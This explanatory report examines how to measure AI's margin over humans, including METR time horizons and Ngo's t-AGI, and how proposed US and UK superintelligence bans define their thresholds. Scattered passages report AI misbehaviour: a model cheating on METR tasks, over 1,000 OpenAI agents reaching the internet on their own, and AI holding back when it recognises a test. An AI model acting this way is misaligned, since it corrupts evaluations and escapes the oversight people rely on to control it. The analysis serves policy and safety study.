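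The human results above come from an analysis that left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because people and AI did not find them similarly difficult. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Most of the average person's results were on tests of common sense, which AI models had found hard, so good scores on them counted as evidence of high capability. For example, three volunteers got every question right on a test of simple visual physics. The skilled generalists had no such easy successes because they had mostly taken difficult science tests.

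This absurd ranking may have arisen because people and machines need separate scales, or because the data were incomplete, since nobody had given the average person the hardest science tests. When the researchers added their own estimates of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked implausibly high. Missing data therefore explain much of the problem, but the added scores were guesses. The sensible order in the main analysis is also weak evidence for a shared scale, because the researchers had already removed the tests that fitted that scale worst.

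*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses tests designed for people to score AI on abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 58%, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. The models did well at mathematics, reading and writing but scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. Hardly anyone with those academic skills has such a poor memory, so a single overall score describes these models much less well than it describes most people. The scale also stops at 100%, so it can't show how far an AI exceeds a well-educated adult on any ability.

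The shared scale is most credible for comparing AI models with each other, and for comparing them with people on technical questions that rank in the same order of difficulty for both. The *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to essentially all cognitive tasks, which would include many that do not fit the scale.

### Passing or failing each task

A tester who can't compare margins across tasks can instead set a threshold for each task and count how many the AI passes. Each threshold can use whatever unit suits the task, so the tester doesn't have to convert chess rating points into missed tumours. For example, the thresholds could be a lead of 400 rating points in chess, half as many errors in reading scans, and a tenth of the cost in translation.

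This approach fits the wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires AI to significantly outperform people on each of nearly all tasks and contains nothing about adding up its leads. It also gives clearer results for Atari. Agent57 passed all 57 games when the threshold was the tester's score, and Fan and colleagues' system passed 24 when the threshold was the world record. The result still depends heavily on which human is chosen, but an enormous score in James Bond counts as only one pass.

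Two recent proposals use thresholds differently. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), an AI reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family of tasks, and its score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead calculates the share of families that the AI passes. The AI passes a family if its average lead over a group of experts is at least, say, 2 times the standard error of that lead.

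That is a test of statistical significance, so an AI with the same average lead could fail with 25 tasks and pass with 100. A threshold meant to identify large leads would need to set a minimum lead in the task's own units.

Counting passes discards information about how far above or below each threshold an AI scored. Suppose one AI narrowly passes all ten tasks in a set. Another is far better than any human at nine of them, including hacking and designing viruses, but narrowly fails the tenth. The first AI has the higher count, but most people would be more worried about the second. A count also can't show that a system is still improving after it has passed everything, or that it is about to pass several tasks at once.

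Capping each score keeps some of this information. Toromanoff and colleagues' benchmark gives an AI credit for beating a world record, but only up to 200%, so one huge success can make up for at most one complete failure. On this scale, the system with 24 records averages 76.67%, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*. But unlike a simple count of records, a capped average still treats a given percentage as equally impressive in every game.

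Setting a separate threshold for each task doesn't entirely remove the need to compare tasks. A developer could argue that a 400-point rating lead in chess is far easier than halving a radiologist's errors, and that its system has passed only where the thresholds were low. To answer that, whoever set the thresholds would have to show that the thresholds were about equally demanding, which requires some way of comparing a margin in chess with a margin in radiology.

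## Comparing margins across tasks in time, money or number of people

To find out whether a 400-point lead in chess is harder to achieve than halving a radiologist's errors, a tester could ask what people would need to match the AI on each task. If a radiologist would need three times as long for each scan and a chess player 50 times as long for each move, the chess lead is larger when measured in human time.

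Let *A* be the score an AI reaches on a task, and *H*(*t*, *n*) the score that *n* people reach after working together for time *t*. The margin can then take several forms:

| Unit | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| Time | The shortest *t* at which one person matches the AI, so that *H*(*t*, 1) ≥ *A* |
| People | The smallest *n* that matches the AI in the time the AI took |
| Money | The cheapest combination of *t* and *n* that matches the AI |
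| Handicap | The most the AI could give up at the start and still win |

To measure a margin in time, testers have to record how a score rises as people work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this, although it compared two groups of people using different AI models rather than comparing people against an AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and they had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, so the newer model's margin was a factor of about 1.8.

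### Handicap matches

Handicaps can measure a lead in chess as well as in Go. In 2016, the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with a different handicap in each. They drew the three games in which Komodo gave up a pawn or slightly more, and Komodo won the fourth, in which Nakamura started with several free moves. Four games are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest Komodo's lead was worth roughly a pawn.

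A handicap in time can apply to chess, Go, programming and translation, whereas nobody can say how many pawns in chess equal the two stones that KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo at Go. If an engine wins with one second per move against a person who has an hour per move, the handicap is a factor of 3,600.

That number depends on how the AI uses its time as well as on how good it is. An AI that finds its best answer in the first second can give up the rest of its time without doing worse. Another AI might do better with a full hour but need all of it to do so, and could therefore give up much less.

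### Ngo's proposal

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating AI by how much time people would need to beat it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI would diagnose patients and sit exams, and a one-month AGI would write large programs and make scientific discoveries.

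To describe AI that is better than any individual, Ngo adds the number of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would do better than all of humanity could in a year.

Time and number of people can describe a margin on one task, but they don't reduce it to a single figure. An AI might beat one person who has ten years and 1,000 people who have a week, yet lose to 1,000 people who have a year. A second AI might beat the 1,000 people who have a year but lose to the one person who has ten. Which AI has the larger margin depends on the combination of time and people chosen for the comparison.

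Ngo limits the people's time but not the AI's, so a one-hour AGI could take a week to answer. Ngo suggests that a principled limit might be a share of the world's computing power, but doubts this would matter much because Ngo expects that an AI able to do a task could almost always do it with a negligible share.

What people already know when the clock starts may matter more. In a comment on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a reader described spending a month or two working out how to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and then being able to answer questions about it almost instantly. The task takes a second if timed from the question, but a month or more if timed from the start of the preparation. Ngo replied that designing a lidar is a one-month task, and that it would be unfair to test an AI on the particular questions one expert had already studied.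 That is reasonable, but testers then have to decide how much of an expert's training belongs to the task.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure in human hours is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is how long a task an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do it.

METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically gets about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

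Each AI then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve for the probability *p* that the AI succeeds on a task of length *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A higher *α* means a more capable AI, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, which gives the shorter horizon 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*).

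A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These imply a slope *β* of about 0.41. On the same curve, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks, so its success rate falls gradually with task length and it would still complete some tasks well beyond its 50% horizon.

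A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes and o3's was about 110 minutes. The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the best models now pass nearly every task in the test. Of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) released in January, only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR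 warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A month later, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. R&D World reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. The model's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

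*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse when the work needed judgement. AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

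None of these horizons measures how far an AI is ahead of people. Suppose an AI completes every one-hour task in a set and none of the longer ones. Its horizon is about an hour, whether it finishes those tasks in a minute or a day, and whether its work barely passes or is better than anyone's. An AI with a 12-hour horizon may not be ahead of people on 12-hour tasks, because it fails half of them and a professional who finishes more than half would be more reliable.

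A tester would also need the AI's own time and the human failure rate to get a margin. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an AI finishes a two-hour task in 20 minutes and the work is equally good, its margin is a factor of six, which the horizon doesn't include.

### The same margin in hours but not in people

Even a true margin in hours can change when a tester counts people instead. Suppose an AI spends ten hours writing a program and ten hours forecasting whether 50 bills will become law. One programmer would need 40 hours to write an equally good program, and one forecaster would need 40 hours to make equally accurate forecasts. In hours, the AI's margin is a factor of four on both jobs.

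Now suppose groups of people have to match the AI in the ten hours it took. Eight hours of the programming must happen in order, because each decision depends on the last, and the team can divide the other 32 hours equally. With *n* programmers, the job takes

8 + 32/*n* hours

so it takes 16 programmers to finish in ten hours.

The forecasters can work separately and average their answers. After ten hours, the average squared gap between one person's forecasts and the best possible ones is 40. Half of this comes from mistakes that all the forecasters share, perhaps because they read the same news, and half from mistakes that are independent. Averaging removes only the independent half, so a group's squared error is

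20 + 20/*n*

If the AI's squared error is 25, four forecasters can match it. At $100 an hour, the results are:

| | Programming | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Time one person needs | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Cost of one person | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| People needed to match the AI in ten hours | 16 | 4 |
| Cost of that group | $16,000 | $4,000 |

The AI's margin in programming equals its margin in forecasting if people work alone, but is four times as large if they have to meet the same deadline as the AI. Both comparisons are correct, but an employer who can wait a week should use the first, and someone worried about a fast cyberattack should use the second.

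Small changes would make either margin infinite. If the AI wrote the program in eight hours, no number of programmers could match it, because the steps that must happen in order take eight hours by themselves. If the AI's squared error were 20, no number of forecasters could match it in ten hours, because averaging their forecasts cannot remove the mistakes they share.

### Margins that no amount of effort can close

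Infinite margins also occur in real tasks. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so no number of them could do a job that requires a response within a hundredth of a second. A cheap electronic sensor can do it, but nobody would call the sensor superintelligent. An infinite margin can therefore be trivial, and infinite margins can't be ranked by size. An infinite margin would mean much more on problems that need better thinking, where Bostrom's quality superintelligence would have its advantage.

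It is also hard to tell an infinite margin from a large one. Suppose a person scores 50 after one hour, 60 after two, 70 after four and 80 after eight, while the AI scores 100. The person will match the AI after 32 hours if every doubling of time keeps adding ten points, but never will if people stop improving at 90. Results from an eight-hour test are consistent with both possibilities, and testing 8 billion people for a year is impossible in practice.

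### Work that does not divide among people

Measuring a margin in number of people assumes that a group can share the work. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had expert advice. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months.

Ngo thinks that even projects much longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be split into parts that don't require understanding the whole. Critics answer that in mathematics, finding the right parts is often the hardest step. An AI that reasoned like an average mathematics student, but enormously faster, might do what a mathematician does in a year without ever being able to do what a mathematician does in 50 years.

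METR's definition of a task avoids part of this problem. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could do it in an hour. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault. Without this rule, anyone could produce an enormous margin in hours by combining many easy jobs into one task.

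### Hours that are not worth the same

Human hours are often an inconsistent unit for comparing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models, using a more flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose as human time increased from about 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily after that. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

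Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, including driving and using a computer. METR found similar growth in the horizons, but their lengths differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

The difference may be large even within software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons at 80% success with the horizons OpenAI and Google had measured on their own staff's work. For the same models, the METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, so they are not METR's own measurements. But ratios this large suggest that an hour of tidy test work is much easier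 for AI than an hour of ordinary office work.

The hours also depend on who is timed. METR's professionals are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that timing systematically faster or slower people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human hours are therefore more reliable for tracking AI progress on one set of tasks than for measuring the size of a lead.

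Measuring a lead in hours can also make a small one look large. If forecasters improve very little after their first day of research, they might need hundreds more hours to match an AI that is one percentage point more accurate. On a task where extra effort helps a lot, people might make up a lead of 20 points in an afternoon. Converting hours into money accounts for a surgeon's hour costing more than a typist's, but it doesn't fix this problem, and the margin then changes whenever wages do.

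### The best individual or all of humanity

Counting people also raises the question of how many the AI should have to beat. Some writers on AI risk reserve the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI so far ahead of humanity as a whole that people would have to transform their abilities to keep up. They use "moderate superintelligence" for AI that is only somewhat better than the best individuals.

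The case for the higher bar is that one brilliant mind doesn't necessarily threaten 8 billion people, who have governments, armies and most of the world's resources. A system that humanity could still outthink might be controllable, and different dangers may call for different precautions. People already use "superintelligence" loosely, so a separate term also prevents arguments in which each side means a different kind of AI.

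Others think the higher bar would miss dangerous systems. A moderate superintelligence might build an overwhelming one within months or years if it had enough computing power. It might also gain power without being far cleverer than everyone else, as some human rulers have done by persuading others to follow them. Whether an AI can overpower people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence, so some critics prefer a term such as "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger directly.

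Whether an AI is compared with the best individual or with a group matters most on tasks where people can combine their work. All the chess players in the world might play only a little better together than the best one does alone, so an engine that easily beats the champion would probably beat the whole group. No individual could design and manufacture a modern computer chip, but thousands of specialists working together do it every year. An AI could be vastly better at this than any one person and still be far worse than the industry.

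"Humanity working together" is an unrealistic opponent, because 8 billion people have never worked together on anything. A fairer comparison might include only as many people as could coordinate, which would make the human side easier to outperform. The number of AI copies needs a similar rule. If a company can run a million copies of a system and they cooperate well, comparing one copy with all of humanity would greatly understate what the copies can do together.

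## Whether a law can rest on such a test

A law that restricts AI based on its ability has to let a developer know in advance whether a system would be illegal, and let a court check afterwards. Legislators now have two ways of drafting such a law. The test in an American bill is how AI compares with people, while the test in a British bill is whether an AI could overpower the state.

### The American bill

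Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in September 2026. Their summary defines a superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The definition requires no margin over human performance, and the summary does not specify which people are the baseline or how much time and money each side gets. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

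Descriptions of the bill differ on whether it would ban an AI that only equals humans. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. An AI exactly as good as people would be legal under those two descriptions but illegal under the wording "match or exceed".

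The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacities to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of these traits involve no comparison with people, but "greatly" raises the same problem as "significantly", because it requires a large margin without specifying its size.

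Critics say the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. In the libertarian magazine Reason in November, Del Schlangen pointed out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether a doubling is "great", but notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

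The main definition may also cover existing systems, depending on which humans they are compared with. Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). There is a strong case that the best models already match or exceed the average adult on a broad range of tasks, but a much weaker case that they match or exceed the best specialist in each field. A prosecutor and a developer could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the developer had committed a crime.

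American courts sometimes strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected part of a sentencing law that required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and decide whether it posed a serious risk of injury. The Court also said that laws can usually apply a standard such as serious risk to what somebody actually did. By that reasoning, a ban based on how a particular system performed in a test would be less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than one based on what its traits "could lead to".

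The sponsors want a threshold that triggers the ban early. In their announcement, they point out that in four years AI went from the first version of ChatGPT to models that companies cannot properly control. They also describe an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. If a developer can be that slow to notice what its systems are doing, a ban that begins only when AI becomes dangerous leaves no time to enforce it.

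On this view, covering today's most advanced models is not a drafting mistake, because the bill would pause advanced AI development anyway until a new federal department had written safety rules. That is a good answer to complaints about the pause, which would be temporary, but a weaker answer to complaints about the listed traits. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but a system capable of such breakthroughs might also speed up AI research.

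The bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse if it does not pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Schlangen notes that S. 5493 uses that term once and never defines it.

Three other American bills would let a regulator set the threshold. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a body in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. This avoids putting a vague comparison into a criminal statute, but the regulator would still have to decide what to test, whom to compare the AI with, and what level of performance is too high.

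### The British bill and the draft treaty

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it has the capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report on the bill by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes almost identical wording.

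The definition doesn't include human cognitive performance, so outperforming humans at something harmless wouldn't make an AI illegal. A chess engine could be rated a thousand points above every human and remain legal. An AI that was worse than most people at nearly everything would still be illegal if it could shut down the country's defences.

The bill still compares AI with people, but the people are now institutions, and the test is which side would win. If the government fixed the weaknesses in its computer networks, a system that had counted as a superintelligence might stop counting as one without having changed. The bill's verbs also set very different bars, since neutralising an army is far harder than circumventing the police, which ordinary criminals do every day. Many cases would therefore depend on how a court read "serious damage".

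An earlier proposal set a higher bar. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three to meet this definition.

The British bill is also unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel has argued that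 the threat will grow the longer countries delay international talks, and wants Britain to raise the subject when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The most extreme definition of this kind is in a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It covers an AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would let it plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Defining the required margin by that outcome explains why the margin matters, but it doesn't specify a score to test for.

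### The danger of proving it too late

Some people who favour a ban object to definitions based on outcomes because the only conclusive proof would be the disaster itself, after which there might be no courts to hear the case. Nobody can run a test in which an AI tries to defeat the British army, for example. Before a disaster, a prosecutor would have to rely on experts' predictions, and the developer would hire experts who predicted the opposite.

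Nuclear agreements avoid this problem by controlling things that inspectors can measure. Inspectors can weigh plutonium without judging whether its owner could destroy a city, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough to make a bomb.

The draft treaty uses the same approach. It treats any group of connected AI chips as a covered cluster if their combined computing power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s. If someone develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the treaty's limits, governments must assume that the aim is superintelligence. An inspector therefore has to count chips and check permits, but does not have to show that the AI could destroy humanity.

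The British draft would make it a crime to try to produce a "material improvement" in any precursor skill. These skills include attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. An improvement is material if a person with expertise in testing AI would consider it a "meaningful increase". This test compares a new AI with an older one instead of with people, which is easier because testers can give both systems the same test on the same day. But "meaningful" is no more exact than "significantly". The government could set numerical thresholds in regulations, but courts would treat them as evidence, not conclusive proof.

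Controls on precursors can also miss the danger they are meant to prevent. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 listed particular models and features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling equally deadly rifles. A limit on chips weakens over time because programmers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, then four years from now 16 chips will be able to do what takes 256 today. The treaty's drafters consider their limit likely to be safe "for some time yet" and would let an international agency change it.

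### Careful and competent human drivers

Britain already has a law that compares a machine with people on one task. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can drive itself safely and legally. In deciding this, the transport secretary must take account of a Statement of Safety Principles, which must be designed to achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and safer roads overall than there would be without self-driving cars.

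While reviewing the law before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission also consulted on requiring cars to be safer than the average human driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. The first standard is easier to meet than the "careful and competent" one, and the second is harder. The Commissions treated the choice as a political one for ministers, because engineering data cannot establish how much risk the public should accept.

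The phrase was already familiar to British courts. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. The baseline describes how people ought to drive, not how a sample of them did. A judge can use that standard to decide whether one driver should have stopped at one junction, but an official approving a whole fleet of cars needs something to measure.

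Crash rates alone take too long to measure for this, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation for American roads showed. Britain has about five road deaths per billion miles, so by the same calculation self-driving cars would have to drive some 600 million miles without a death just to show that they match the average driver.

Regulators can instead specify what a careful driver would do in a particular situation. UN Regulation 157, an international standard for cars that keep themselves in lane, includes a model of a skilled driver for cases such as another car cutting in. If the model driver would have avoided a collision, the automated car must avoid it too. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking force, which slows the car at 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 kilometres an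 hour, this driver needs about 42 metres to stop. A car that started braking half a second after the danger appeared, and then braked in the same way, would need about 11 metres less.

Such a model gives every tester the same human baseline, much as Waymo's simulated ideal driver did. But it covers only the situations someone has thought to model. It wouldn't show whether a car would stop for a school bus or obey a police officer's hand signals. In June 2025, Britain's Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to write the safety principles and how to measure whether cars meet them. It aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act also requires the government to monitor authorised cars on the road and report on their performance every year, so approval doesn't depend entirely on tests beforehand.

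The Act is good evidence that a law can rest on a comparison between a machine and people. Parliament chose the baseline and left the detailed tests to officials, who can revise them. But driving is unusually well suited to such a comparison, because millions of people drive every day and broadly agree on what bad driving looks like. There is no similar standard for a careful and competent designer of AI systems.

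A ban on superintelligence would also give developers a reason to want their AI to do badly on the test. A car company wants its car to do well, so officials have to watch for exaggerated results. An AI company that would lose its product if it outperformed people could test it with poor instructions or too little time. A car also stays off the road if nobody can tell whether it is as safe as a careful driver, whereas a simple ban on AI that outperforms people would leave an AI legal if nobody could tell whether it does.

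### What a workable clause would fix

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase like "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. A law also has to specify who applies the definition and who can revise it.

Suppose a legislature wanted to require a licence for AI that significantly outperforms people at finding flaws that hackers could use. The clause might apply to any AI that, in 200 programs it has not seen before, finds at least twice as many of these flaws as the best of ten professional teams. Each team would have two weeks per program, and the AI could spend up to $10,000 per program and use the best available tools. An independent laboratory would run the test during training and after every major update. The developer would have to show that the system fell short of the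 margin or apply for a licence.

Each part of this clause could be stricter or more lenient:

| What the clause fixes | Covers more systems | Covers fewer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline group | Typical professionals | The best team in the world |
| Test conditions for the AI | A large budget and the best tools | One cheap attempt without tools |
| Criterion | The best result from many attempts | Success on every attempt |
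| Margin | A tie | Ten times as many flaws |
| Tester | An independent laboratory with full access | The developer |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show the AI is below the line | The government must show it is above the line |
| Date of measurement | During training and after every update | Once, at release |

Someone who thinks it far worse to permit a dangerous system than to ban a harmless one should prefer the middle column, and someone who thinks the opposite should prefer the right-hand one. If permitting a dangerous system is *r* times as bad as banning a harmless one, and the probability that a system is dangerous is *p*, a ban has the lower expected cost when

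*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

If banning a safe system is as bad as permitting a dangerous one, the government should ban any system that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If permitting a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as banning a safe one, it should ban any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

People disagree enormously about *r*. The think tank ITIF (2026) called the American bill a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. In a statement quoted by Cappelletti, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz supported the bill and said that the most likely outcome of current AI development is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A legislature can lift a mistaken ban, though too late for people who died waiting for a treatment, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. That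 is a strong reason to think *r* is well above 1.

It doesn't follow that a government should ban everything that might conceivably be dangerous. If the harm were infinite, the formula would justify banning any system with the slightest chance of causing it, including a spam filter. A ban in one country may also do little good if developers elsewhere build the same system. Casar acknowledged that this was why some people in the technology industry opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. If a ban would prevent only a tenth of the risk, the benefit of banning a dangerous system falls to a tenth, and so does *r*.

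### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can decide a case by itself when a test is small. In the earlier example with 50 cases on each side, the AI led people by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 26. Suppose a law applied to leads of 15 points or more. The interval extends well above and well below 15, so the government would fail if it had to prove that the lead is at least 15 points, and so would the developer if it had to prove that the lead is smaller.

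The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers will want. A developer benefits from a small, imprecise test if the government must prove its case, but has a reason to pay for a better one if it must prove that its own system is below the line. At the same accuracy rates, a test with about 1,100 cases on each side would narrow the interval to between 9 and 15 points, and a slightly larger test would be enough to show that the system is below the line.

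But a confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the AI did badly because the developer gave it poor tools, or because it recognised the test and held back, a larger test would narrow the interval without correcting the error. A law that put the burden on developers would therefore need independent testers who could try to get the best performance out of the system, and penalties for hiding results. The British draft would make giving the government false information about precursors, or destroying required records, a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

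Independence matters for the definition as well as the test. Aguilera Briones likens a definition written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The definition may be good, but the public has less reason to trust it. Campaigners who want a ban also have an interest in the verdict, so the same caution applies to their definitions.

The date of measurement affects where the line should be. A regulator needs time to test a system and act on the result, and AI may improve in the meantime. If an ability doubles every *d* months and enforcement takes *m* months, the legal threshold should be no higher than

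dangerous level / 2^(*m*/*d*)

TasteVal found that AI's efficiency at research was doubling about every three months. At that rate, a regulator who needed six months to act would have to set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. This supports the American sponsors' argument for an early threshold, but such a threshold will also cover some systems that are not yet dangerous.

The human side of the comparison also needs a fixed date, since better tools would keep raising the standard an AI has to meet. A law could limit the professional teams to tools available on a particular date, as Genewein and colleagues do in their imaginary comparison. Testers would then have to find experts willing to work with increasingly outdated software, or rely on results recorded when the law took effect.

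Criminal penalties make it harder to set a low threshold for action, because courts convict people only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. If that means 95% certainty, the formula implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A safety regulator who thinks missing a dangerous system is 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one would want to act whenever the probability of danger was above 5%, so no single standard of proof can suit both the courts and this regulator.

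The British draft tries to close the gap with presumptions. If a developer's work has produced a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court must presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. British courts sometimes read presumptions against a defendant narrowly to protect the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty, so this one might be weaker than its drafters intend.

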